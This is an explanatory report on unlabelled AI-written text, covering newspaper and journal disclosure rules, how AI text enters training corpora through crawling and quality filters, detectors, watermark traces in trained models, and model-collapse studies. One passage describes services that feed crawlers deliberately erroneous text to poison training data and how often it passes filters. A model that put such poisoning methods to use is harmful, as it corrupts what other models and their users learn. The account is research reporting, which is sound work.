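The *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion section bars its staff from letting AI draft columns or editorials, but does not require outside contributors to tell readers about AI use. Paul Gigot explained the policy in a column quoted by Roush (2026) in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*. Readers, he wrote, "need to know we're not subcontracting our ideas or prose" to a machine. He was more lenient towards outside contributors, who are not professional writers and often employ speechwriters.

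The *New York Times* is much stricter. In May 2026 it reminded freelancers not to submit anything that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced. They also may not put their drafts into such a tool, according to the memo reprinted in Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. They may use AI for "high-level brainstorming" if they don't paste in their material. The reminder came soon after the paper corrected an article by its Canada bureau chief that contained an AI-fabricated quotation, as Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) notes.

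Some rules also cover editing. Albergotti reports that the *Washington Post* requires guest writers to confirm that their submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". Read literally, that rules out using a spell-checker. *The Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper, bans AI copy editing, including with Grammarly. Its *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* treats putting AI-generated text in a draft without telling the editors as plagiarism.

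The *Journal* and the *Times* have different AI policies, but neither gives readers a label. Guest writers at the *Journal* may use a model without disclosing it. Contributors to the *Times* who disclosed AI drafting would be admitting that they had broken the rules, so they have a strong reason to keep quiet. Most local newspapers have no public AI policy, and *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found that very few of the articles flagged for AI use disclosed it.

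### Journals, conferences and arXiv

Academic publishers more often allow AI if authors disclose it, as the ICLR conference does. Few authors seem to comply. In 2025, Evanko and Natale reported on submissions to American Association for Cancer Research journals, which require disclosure. A detector found signs of AI in 23 percent of the abstracts submitted in 2024, but fewer than a quarter of the authors who appeared to have used AI had disclosed it.

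Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found an even wider gap when they compared the policies of more than 5,000 journals with the papers those journals published. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy on AI, usually one that required disclosure. But of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 whose full text they examined, only 76, or about one in 1,000, disclosed AI use. That is far below any estimate of how many papers contain AI-edited text. A search of published papers misses disclosures that authors made only on a submission form, and some authors may have thought a grammar check too minor to mention, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap.

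Bans have not worked much better, judging by the results at ICML and NeurIPS. arXiv has instead tried penalties and limits that don't depend on knowing who wrote the text. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as references to papers that don't exist or, in an example from 404 Media, a leftover comment in which the model offers to make changes. The rule punishes carelessness, so it doesn't affect authors who use a model for the whole paper and check the result carefully.

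Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026) announced the rule in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explaining that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. In September 2026 the site received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

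The limit applies only to whoever submits the paper, so large collaborations could take turns submitting, as the physics blogger telescoper (2026) points out. A per-person limit also does little about the growth in mathematics, which Contaldi traced mainly to a larger number of authors.

Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is now setting the pace of science by how much time its volunteers have, and notes that rejected papers also count towards the limit. The post opens with a disclosure that Avasthi "ranted to Claude", had it organise the complaints into a blog post, then argued with it and revised the draft wherever the two disagreed. If this account is accurate, readers know where the ideas came from, who produced the first draft and how it was revised, a history they could not get from a detector or watermark.

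### The cost of admitting it

Disclosing AI use can hurt a writer even when the text is good. In an experiment by Nakano and colleagues, readers generally thought less of a writer after learning that the writer had used AI, although the wording had not changed.

Isley and colleagues' study of real decisions supports the same conclusion. Applicants to a master's programme signed a statement that they had not received prohibited writing help, and from 2023 the statement explicitly covered generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56 percent of applicants still submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified with high confidence as AI-written, including 69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic ones.

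Essays improved around the time ChatGPT arrived, especially in grammar, style and clarity. In 2023 and 2024, however, applicants with AI-written essays were less likely to be admitted. Each such essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission, before adjusting for differences between applicants. The researchers then used double machine learning, which predicted both AI use and admission from about 400 characteristics, including test scores and age, and looked for a relationship between the parts it could not predict. After this adjustment, the penalty was 1.5 percentage points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the average AI user, who submitted 2.3 such essays.

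When the researchers also adjusted for the quality of the essays, the penalty rose to 2.6 points each, or about 6 points for the average user. Better writing seems to have partly offset the penalty for using AI. An applicant who used a model without arousing suspicion might have kept the benefit and avoided the penalty, which is a strong incentive to hide AI use. The second adjustment is less reliable, though, because AI use affects essay quality.

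The admissions office did not run essays through a detector, so any penalty must have come from readers' own impressions. The five officers who judged how likely essays were to be AI-written also rated their quality, and they gave markedly lower ratings to those they considered "very likely AI". Suspicion was still associated with lower ratings after the researchers adjusted for an automated measure of quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essay.

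This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, in which officers would read identical essays with different labels. The officers in this study may have disliked a blandness that the automated measure missed, and also taken it as a sign of AI. The admission figures have a similar weakness, because AI users may differ from other applicants in ways that the files do not record. The programme also prohibited AI, so the officers may have been punishing applicants for breaking a rule. Readers of a newspaper that allows AI might react less strongly.

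A writer might stay silent about using AI even if getting caught would be worse than disclosing it. Suppose that disclosure lowers readers' trust in a columnist by 10 points, and getting caught lowers it by 30. The columnist loses less trust on average by staying silent as long as the chance of getting caught is below one in three. A rule changes this calculation only if it makes getting caught more likely or more damaging, or makes disclosure less damaging.

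### The case against compulsory labels

Some opponents of labels regard AI as an ordinary tool. Druckenmiller compared it to a calculator and told Stein that its use was irrelevant because the column was his message. But a column's wording, unlike a calculator's result, is partial evidence of how carefully the writer thought. Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, told Stein that AI use raises questions about how much time and thought went into a piece. Druckenmiller said he had rejected many of the model's suggestions, which partly answers those questions, but readers of the column could not have known that.

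Gigot's comparison with speechwriters is harder to dismiss, because newspapers rarely disclose human ghostwriters either. A critic could reply that newspapers should disclose both. Gigot also assumes, in his own rule for staff, that readers care who wrote the prose. Perhaps they care less when the author is an investor they read for his views on bonds, but then a short note about AI should do the newspaper little harm.

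Another objection is that a label can mislead. "Written with AI" could describe an essay that a model shortened, as with Hausmann's column in the *Financial Times*, or one that it generated from a single sentence. Readers who assume the latter will be unfair to a writer who only had a draft shortened. The EU tries to avoid this by exempting standard editing, which under the Commission's definition must not materially change a text's meaning, style or intent. But people often ask a model to polish a draft because they want a better style, so many ordinary requests fall near the limit of that exemption. A sentence or two about what the model did, like Avasthi's, would be fairer and more useful than a standard label.

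Partial compliance also makes a missing label unreliable. Suppose that 30 of 100 op-eds contain AI text and five of those are labeled. Of the 95 unlabeled op-eds, 25 still contain AI text, so a reader who takes a missing label as a sign of human authorship would be wrong about 26 percent of the time. Only the five writers who disclosed their AI use would face the penalty for it. If the pattern in the admissions study holds elsewhere, people writing outside their home country would have the most AI use to disclose and would lose the most by disclosing it.

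These are good arguments against relying on a public label alone, but writers could disclose AI use to their editors. A journal could ask every author how they used AI and withhold the answers until the reviewers had scored the paper. That would remove much of the reason to lie and still record how the text was produced. It would also force editors to decide in advance which uses they accept, which the editors of The Martello Journal admitted they had never done.

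## How does AI text enter collections presumed human, and can it be taken out?

Suppose a beekeeper gives a model six notes about keeping hives through the winter in March 2026, then publishes the resulting article on a personal blog under their own name. Model developers take much of their training text from public web pages, so this post can reach a training set without anyone asking who wrote it. It first passes through a crawl, text extraction, duplicate removal and a quality filter, then joins the final mixture, though the order of the middle steps varies.

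### From blog post to training set

Common Crawl's program visits the blog in July and stores the page as the server sent it, along with its address and the time of capture. The stored page includes the beekeeper's name and, if the site shows one, the date of the post. The notes and the conversation with the model were never on the site, so the archive has no record of them.

Collections often keep the time a page was captured after losing the name it was published under. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that feed machine-made nonsense to web crawlers, found one page of it in FineWeb, a large public training corpus. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's capture to the second. A date in such a corpus can therefore show when a crawler visited, which for the beekeeper's post is four months after publication.

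Crawlers also miss many pages because some sites block them. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites containing misinformation do. Professional journalism would then make up a smaller share of the collected text than of the web.

Next, a program extracts the main text from the page's code and discards menus and footers. It may also discard the beekeeper's name, or leave it as a stray line not marked as a byline. A note at the foot of the page saying that AI helped could also be lost. People who prepare text collections often treat names as clutter. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese test collection for AI detectors, lists author names and source addresses among the extraneous elements in its human texts. The choice of extraction program also affects how much text remains. *AICC* (2025) applied identical later filters to the output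 of two extraction methods and kept 372 billion tokens from one and 317 billion from the other.

Software then looks for pages that share most of their wording and keeps one copy. If another site has republished the post under a different name, the surviving copy may have the wrong byline, and the evidence that two people claimed the same text is gone. This step removes copies whether or not a machine wrote them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that a service that generates new text for every visitor produced 14 different documents in 14 captures, while a home-made generator that reused its pages produced only 55 in 179. A model that writes a new article for each request would also leave few duplicates to remove.

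A quality filter scores the remaining text, and the builders keep pages above a threshold. Some also use the score in the final mixture. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 model whose developers sort pages into quality tiers and give each tier a different weight, so a high-scoring page can count for more in training.

Developers usually label the mixture by kind of text rather than by author. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 8.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, science and mathematics, reasoning, books and synthetic data. The beekeeper's post would count as web text, because "synthetic" there seems to mean text that developers knowingly generated. The report's developers replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders in the collections they gathered themselves. This protects privacy but removes one of the last clues to who published a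 page.

A post that the beekeeper wrote without AI could still reach a model in AI wording. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes developers who have a model paraphrase web pages, for example in the style of Wikipedia, and then train on both versions. Those developers can label the paraphrases as synthetic, but nobody handling the data knows whether a person or a model wrote the original post.

### Do quality filters favour AI text?

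Two well-known quality filters were trained to recognize good text partly from language models' output. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways to build training sets, trained one of them on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half random web pages, and kept the top-scoring tenth of the pages it filtered. The good examples came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as synthetic.

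A model trained on pages filtered this way scored 41.0 on a group of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The score was 35.7 when the filter used Wikipedia articles as its good examples. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep such a filter, even if it also lets in more AI text.

The other filter produced FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), FineWeb-Edu's builders had Meta's language model Llama 3 rate the educational value of web pages, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5 reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

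Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this filter and two similar ones on 100,000 web pages. They had a model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and roughly 5 to 7 percent of the pages, depending on the filter, went from failing to passing. The experiment had no human rewriters, so it can't separate the effect of AI wording from the effect of encyclopedic style. But models readily produce tidy explanatory prose, and the filters give such prose higher scores.

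The filters can also give high scores to machine-made text that is wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the output of Poison Fountain, a service that sends crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The *DataComp-LM* classifier scored 42.6 percent of this text above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2 percent of real English web pages. But only 0.1 percent survived the other rules in the same pipeline. The text looks like technical documentation, which may explain both results.

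None of these studies compares ordinary AI articles with human articles on the same subjects, so the size of any advantage is unknown. Filters also differ in which text they score highly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu filter with one based on *DataComp-LM* and found that only 368 websites appeared in both filters' top 1,000.

Even a filter that only mildly favors AI text would noticeably raise its share, though. If 25 percent of the pages are AI-written, and the filter keeps 15 percent of those but only 10 percent of the human ones, AI-written pages make up 33 percent of what remains.

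Using a language model to pick out human writing doesn't solve the problem, because the model can identify fluent text, but fluency is poor evidence that a person wrote it. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), for example, defines high-quality text as human-written, continuous English from the main part of a website, and uses a language model to judge which lines qualify.

### Word counts, Wikipedia and search answers

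In September 2024, Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a free dataset of how often people use words in many languages. Speer's main reason was that the web, one of the dataset's sources, had filled up with AI text, so new counts would no longer measure human usage. Twitter and Reddit had also restricted access to their data. The existing counts run to about 2021 and remain usable as a record of word use up to then.

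Wikipedia has the same problem but keeps much better records. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) found in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* that detectors flagged more than 5 percent of new English articles from August 2024, at a cut-off that flagged 1 percent of older ones. Wikipedia stores every version of an article with the time of each edit, so someone who wants human text can take the last version from before ChatGPT. Articles created since then have no such version.

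AI text can also reach readers without passing through a training set. A chatbot with web search finds pages while it answers a question and cites them as sources. In an audit from May 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four such services. They collected 26,266 cited sources and could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram flagged about 16 percent of those as AI-generated. The share was about 28 percent for Copilot, 15 percent for Gemini, 9 percent for Perplexity and 7 percent for ChatGPT.

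About 97 percent of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most-cited websites, which fits the finding that AI text is most common on sites with few incoming links. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages for disclosures and found none. Pangram may well have missed some AI pages. The audit doesn't show that the services favor AI pages, because nobody measured the AI share among the pages they could have cited instead.

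### Stopping the clock in 2022

The simplest remedy is to use only text from before late 2022. The pool behind *DataComp-LM* contains all of Common Crawl's data from before 2023, about 200 billion documents, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) says it probably contains only a small amount of AI text. This cut-off is dependable when it is based on capture time, because a page that a crawler stored in 2021 can't contain a sentence written in 2024. The date printed on a page is much weaker evidence of when its text was written.

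Some sources can't be filtered precisely enough to exclude everything written after ChatGPT's release. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a reference collection of about 600 billion tokens, restricted to material from December 2022 or earlier "wherever source-side filtering is feasible". Its Reddit posts and some of its news run to the end of that month, so they include the first weeks after the release.

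A detector can't confirm that an old collection is free of AI text. Even after correcting for errors, Visokay and colleagues estimated that 0.8 to 4.9 percent of web pages from 2019 contained AI text, depending on how well linked the sites were, when the true share must have been close to zero.

The larger drawback of a collection that stops in 2022 is that it has nothing about later events and no examples of how people write now. Developers of detectors still rely on such collections because the labels are so accurate. In *DeBERTa-Sentinel*, presented in August 2026, Rehman and Islam (2026) took the human samples for their detector from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They reason that a corpus compiled in 2019 contains no algorithmically generated text, which is nearly right, though it may include a few automated news stories.

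Rehman and Islam had three model families paraphrase the old texts, and the finished detector distinguished human from AI versions with 97.5 percent accuracy. But the human texts in the test were also from 2019, so the result is of little use for estimating how often the detector would wrongly flag someone writing in 2026, who may have picked up words from models.

### Filtering newer pages with a detector

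For newer text, a builder can run a detector and delete what it flags. Take a billion pages, a quarter of them AI-written, which is close to the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for Common Crawl in August 2026. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate gives these results:

| | Before filtering | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written pages | 250 million | 225 million | 25 million |
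| Human-written pages | 750 million | 7.5 million | 742.5 million |

The AI share falls from 25 percent to about 3.3 percent. In general, with p for the AI share before filtering, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate:

```
AI share left = p × (1 - s) / [ p × (1 - s) + (1 - p) × (1 - f) ]
```

A sensitivity of 90 percent is optimistic for a free detector. With Open Pangram's sensitivity of 73 percent for English text, 8.3 percent of the remaining pages would be AI-written.

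Whether 3.3 percent is low enough depends on the purpose, and for a project like wordfreq it might not be. If models use a word 50 times as often as people do, it would still appear about 2.6 times as often in the filtered collection as in human text. The remaining AI pages are also the hardest for the detector to recognise, so running it again would achieve nothing.

The 7.5 million deleted human pages are a small fraction of the total, but false positives cluster, so a filter could remove most of a small group's pages while barely changing the overall count. It would also delete human essays that a model had translated, which a builder might want to keep.

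The computing required is another obstacle. Applying the FineWeb-Edu classifier to FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, which are powerful data-centre processors. That classifier has 110 million adjustable settings and Open Pangram has about 3 billion, so screening the same text with Open Pangram might take about 30 times as long. This is a rough estimate, because the two programs may process different amounts of each page.

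Deleting whole pages is especially wasteful when only a paragraph is AI-written. A watermark could help locate that paragraph if its owner cooperated. In tests of *TextSeal* (2026), a detector that searched section by section found a block of 400 marked tokens in a 12,000-token document. A test of the whole document stopped working beyond about 4,000 tokens. The section-by-section search was much less reliable when the marked text was scattered in five pieces.

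### Scoring a whole corpus

A builder may only need to know whether a batch of text contains too much AI writing to use. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, published in September, propose a score for a whole corpus or a large piece of one. It combines three measurements:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly word sequences become rarer as one moves from the most common to the least common
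- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is

The researchers expect AI text to reduce variety, thin out rare phrases and make the three models agree more. They take the same measurements on a reference sample of human text from before the spread of language models, and calculate how far the new corpus is from it:

```
score = sqrt( (f - μ)ᵀ × Σ⁻¹ × (f - μ) )
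```

Here f is the list of three measurements, μ is their average in the reference sample, and Σ describes how much they vary and how strongly they are correlated. If the three were uncorrelated, and a corpus differed from the reference by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations, the score would be the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, which is 3. When two measurements are correlated, Σ keeps the formula from counting the same difference twice.

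The score treats a difference in either direction as suspicious. This helps because Shan and colleagues found that text from recent models had a more varied vocabulary than human text, the opposite of what Myakala and colleagues expect.

The researchers choose a cut-off by scoring further clean samples to see how high the scores go by chance. When they set it using the same 15 documents that had served as the reference, they wrongly flagged 21 percent of the clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples instead of the intended 5 percent. Using a separate set of 100 documents reduced this to 4.4 percent. But most of these "human" samples came from templates, and real contracts and medical notes vary more.

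The score ranked test corpora by their AI share with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 is perfect), but vocabulary variety alone reached 0.97. The contamination consisted of repetitive templates that the researchers wrote by hand, which are much easier to spot than a competent model's prose.

Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the score on text from models trained on AI text, although that problem motivated the work. They also say they haven't compared it with averaging the results of an ordinary detector such as Binoculars, or checked whether it still works with a different set of scoring models.

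Removing the pieces that SynthSentry scores highest has also not been shown to improve a model trained on the rest. In a very small trial, a model learned eight invented facts almost perfectly even from a corpus that was 70 percent contaminated, which left little room for improvement. Removing three-quarters of the corpus made the results worse because it deleted some of the facts. SynthSentry's design is promising but so far has little evidence behind it, and it still requires a clean sample from before 2022.

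### Asking writers and buying archives

A builder can instead try to establish where text comes from before collecting it. A licence for a newspaper's archive, for example, can come with publication dates, bylines and someone to ask about them. An older publication date is very good evidence that a person wrote the article. For newer articles, the evidence is only as good as the newspaper's own records of AI use. A publisher could promise in the contract that people wrote everything, but it may not know whether its freelancers used AI.

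Asking writers whether they used AI also has limits. Most of the applicants in Isley and colleagues' 2025 data seem to have used AI despite signing a statement that ruled it out. Paying people to write new text doesn't guarantee that it's human-written either, since crowd workers have used ChatGPT for tasks that researchers believed people were doing.

Recording the writing process gives much stronger evidence. The labels in Dycke and colleagues' collection, for example, come from logs, so they don't depend on a detector or on anyone's honesty. The method suits test sets and small reference samples, where certainty matters most, but nobody could produce trillions of tokens with it. Anyone building a collection that large from recent text will have to accept some pages of unknown origin.

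### Traces in the trained model

Watermarked text in a training set can leave a detectable trace in the resulting model. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had one model write 100,000 instructions and answers with a green-list watermark, with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list. They then fine-tuned an older model on mixtures with different amounts of this text.

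To test the older model, the researchers fed it marked text and recorded which token it thought most likely to come next at each point. A model that had never trained on marked text should pick a green token about 25 percent of the time. Over 225,000 independent predictions, chance would produce a share as high as 25.4 percent only about once in 100,000 tries. The researchers found evidence at least that strong when 5 percent of the training text was marked. When they could see only the model's answers, not its predictions, about 10 percent had to be marked.

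Further training on human text weakened the trace without erasing it. The probability of getting such a result by chance rose from about one in 10^15 to one in 10^8, which is still very strong evidence. The design of the watermark mattered more. The trace was very strong when the green list depended on one preceding token, but almost vanished when it depended on four. These experiments involved fine-tuning on about 14 million tokens, so they don't show how strong a trace would be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a far larger corpus.

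The test can also flag a model that was never trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues had to exclude repeated phrases to avoid such false positives. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) adds that a model may produce too many green tokens simply because it resembles the model that wrote the marked text.

In *Radioactive Feedback* (October 2026), a model acquired a mark from another model's numerical scores alone, without training on any text the other model had written. The mark again remained detectable after further training, and a deliberate attempt to remove it only weakened it. Deleting every AI-written page from a corpus would therefore not necessarily keep a model free of another model's influence.

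## What does unlabelled AI text do to the models trained on it?

Models trained on recent web pages learn partly from the output of earlier models. Many people worry that this will cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations. Whether it does depends heavily on details such as whether new text replaces old text in the training data or is added to it.

### Copying a bell curve

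Suppose heights in a large population follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A program fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 people and draws 100 invented heights from it. It then fits a new curve to the invented heights, draws 100 more from that curve and repeats. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies this loop with the same sample size.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. It measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the sampled heights as the true average is. It therefore slightly underestimates the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With M samples in each round, the expected variance after t rounds is:

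```
expected variance = (1 - 1/M)^t × original variance
```

When M is 100, the variance falls by an average of 1 percent a round, leaving about 37 percent after 100 rounds. Very tall and very short people gradually vanish from the invented population. Most runs keep less variance than the average, because a few runs that happen to stay wide raise it. A typical run keeps only about 13 percent.

A corrected formula removes the underestimate, so the expected variance no longer shrinks. But in a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36 percent of its starting value after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that even then the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average height also wanders, because nothing pulls it back to the true value.

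Rare phrases can disappear when models are trained on other models' output. In a sample of 2,000 documents, a phrase found in one document in 100 is almost certain to appear, but a phrase found in one in 1,000 has a 14 percent chance of being missing. A model that only counted phrases could never write the missing phrase, and neither could any model trained only on its output. Real language models can recombine words they have seen, so the loss need not be permanent.

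### The language model experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model published by Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then gave it each 64-token block of those articles and had it predict the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used that model to produce another, and repeated the process for nine generations.

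The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles it had not seen (lower is better). When later generations trained on no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

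The bell curve gives a similar result. If each height has a 10 percent chance of coming from a real person, the expected variance levels off at about 95 percent of the original.

The experiment was also harsher than ordinary training because the researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of choosing words at random. This probably removed some variety in every round. The models often repeated themselves, but penalising repetition made the results worse, so repetition alone doesn't explain the decline.

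### Adding text instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each model's text replaces the earlier training data. They trained sequences of small models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of stories of the same size as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, successive models got worse at predicting unseen stories. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones, later models did as well as the first or slightly better.

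GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment contained no human text. It shows that keeping the original text protects later models, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The team also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. In this setting, each round adds some random error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first round's error.

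| What each model trains on | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest data only, always the same amount | 1 | 100 | None |
| The newest data only, i times as much in round i | 1/i | 5.2 | None |
| All data so far | 1/i² | 1.63 | 1.64 |

If the data from every round is kept, the new batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its random error therefore shifts the fit by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. These additions shrink so fast that their sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64.

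Xu, He and Cheng (2025) proved in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that when models train only on the newest data, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly to prevent collapse, at least when the fitting method has no systematic bias.

A model can lose details even when its average error stays bounded. In another of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a growing collection of face images still produced faces that differed in major ways, such as gender, but seemed to stop producing glasses and other accessories.

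### How a small share can do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They also studied linear regression, but with a fixed share of synthetic data that differs systematically from real data. With plenty of data, the error is approximately:

```
error = σ² × d/n + p² × c²
```

Here d is the number of quantities the model has to learn, n is the number of training examples and σ² is the random noise in them. The synthetic share is p, and c² measures how far the synthetic data are from the real data. Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can never fall below p² × c².

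Suppose that σ² and c² are both 1. With a synthetic share of 25 percent, the error can't fall below 0.0625, and the two terms are equal at 16 examples per quantity. With a share of 1 percent, the limit is 0.0001, and the terms are equal only at 10,000 examples per quantity. The paper's best-known claim is that even 1 percent of synthetic data can cause collapse. In this theory, "collapse" means that extra data eventually stop helping, which is much milder than a model producing nonsense.

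The two teams reached different conclusions because they assumed different kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed random errors, which partly cancel out as data accumulate. Dohmatob and colleagues assumed that synthetic examples are all wrong in the same way, so adding more of them doesn't help. AI text on the web probably contains both kinds of error. If a thousand articles misdate an event, they do less damage when their dates differ than when they all give the same wrong date.

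Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of two sets of children's stories, one written by the much larger model Mixtral and one by a small GPT-2 model. When even a moderate share of the stories came from the small model, the trained models improved more slowly as they were given more text. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point.

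### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some require a catastrophic or endless rise in error, others count any rise, and others concern the loss of variety or of rare cases. In one study of image models, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

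Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Gerstgrasser study, consider a catastrophic decline unlikely, but they expect models to lose some rare material and don't know how much or how quickly. They calculated how long total collapse, in which only one item survives, would take in a simple counting model like the one with phrases above. The expected number of generations is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse, though rare items would disappear far sooner.

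### How the web differs from these experiments

Old human text stays available when a company trains a new model, so accumulation describes the web better than replacement does. But developers don't train on everything they collect. Schaeffer and colleagues report that when each model trains on a sample of the growing collection, its error seems to stabilise, but nobody has proved that it must.

People also supply information that a closed loop lacks. The beekeeper's notes in the previous section contain firsthand observations, which reach the web even if a model writes every sentence of the post. Writers also throw away bad drafts and correct some errors, which makes published AI text better than unfiltered model output. But this selection can reduce variety if most people keep the most polished-sounding draft.

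The web differs most from the reassuring experiments in its coverage of recent subjects. Someone training a model to answer questions about 2026 can't draw on a large stock of human writing from before ChatGPT, and AI text makes up a larger share of new pages than of old ones. A model could therefore keep its knowledge of medieval churches while learning about the 2026 elections mostly from other models' summaries.

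### Synthetic text on purpose

Developers often add AI text to training data deliberately, because good human text is scarce and a model can turn a messy page into a clear one. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to find out when this helps. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text: rephrased web pages, and textbook chapters that a model wrote from outlines. They judged each model by how well it predicted unseen text.

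With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web pages reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages did not produce this speedup, and training only on textbook chapters gave clearly worse results than training on web pages. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30 percent.

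Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that much larger shares can help. They had models turn web pages into tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials, then trained new models on mixtures with different shares of this synthetic text. Models trained with any share from 10 to 90 percent did better than those trained on a strong web-only collection. Their average score on 12 tests peaked at 16.8 with a share of 60 to 80 percent, compared with 13.8 for the web-only collection.

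The different measures may explain much of the gap between 30 percent and 60 to 80 percent. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used tests, many of which consist of questions about facts or a passage. Training on question-and-answer pages could improve test scores without making a model better at predicting a blog post. Consistent with this, the reformatted text lowered scores on a test of choosing the likely next step in an everyday scene.

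Both studies found that models did better when trained on a mix of synthetic text and human-style web text than on synthetic text alone. For tutorials, adding web text raised the score from 12.3 to 14.3. Neither study tested repeated rounds, in which each model writes training text for the next, so neither rules out a slow loss of variety over many generations.

### What a missing label takes away

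Developers who add synthetic text to a training set have less precise control over the amount if the set already contains unlabelled AI text. If a developer follows Kang and colleagues and makes 30 percent of the set from rephrased pages, but a quarter of the remaining web pages are also AI-written, the true share of AI text is 47.5 percent. That may do little harm with rephrased pages, but Kang and colleagues found that a mixture with one-third synthetic textbook chapters eventually beat web pages alone, while one with two-thirds did worse.

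The developer also knows which model wrote the synthetic text and from what input. This let Niklaus and colleagues compare mathematics problems written by different models. Qwen 3 followed the required format perfectly, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with identical text. SmolLM2 often left solutions incomplete, but none of its openings appeared more than three times. The models trained on SmolLM2's output scored higher. The researchers attribute this mainly to the output's greater variety, although the two sets of problems also differed in other ways. Someone who finds similar pages on the web can't look up or change the model or prompt that produced them.

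The quality of unlabelled AI text is also harder to check. A developer can compare a rephrased page with the original and discard the new version if a fact has changed, but there is no original to compare with an unlabelled article. The developer may also run that article through its own rephrasing program, and would then count the result as one generation removed from human writing when it is really two.

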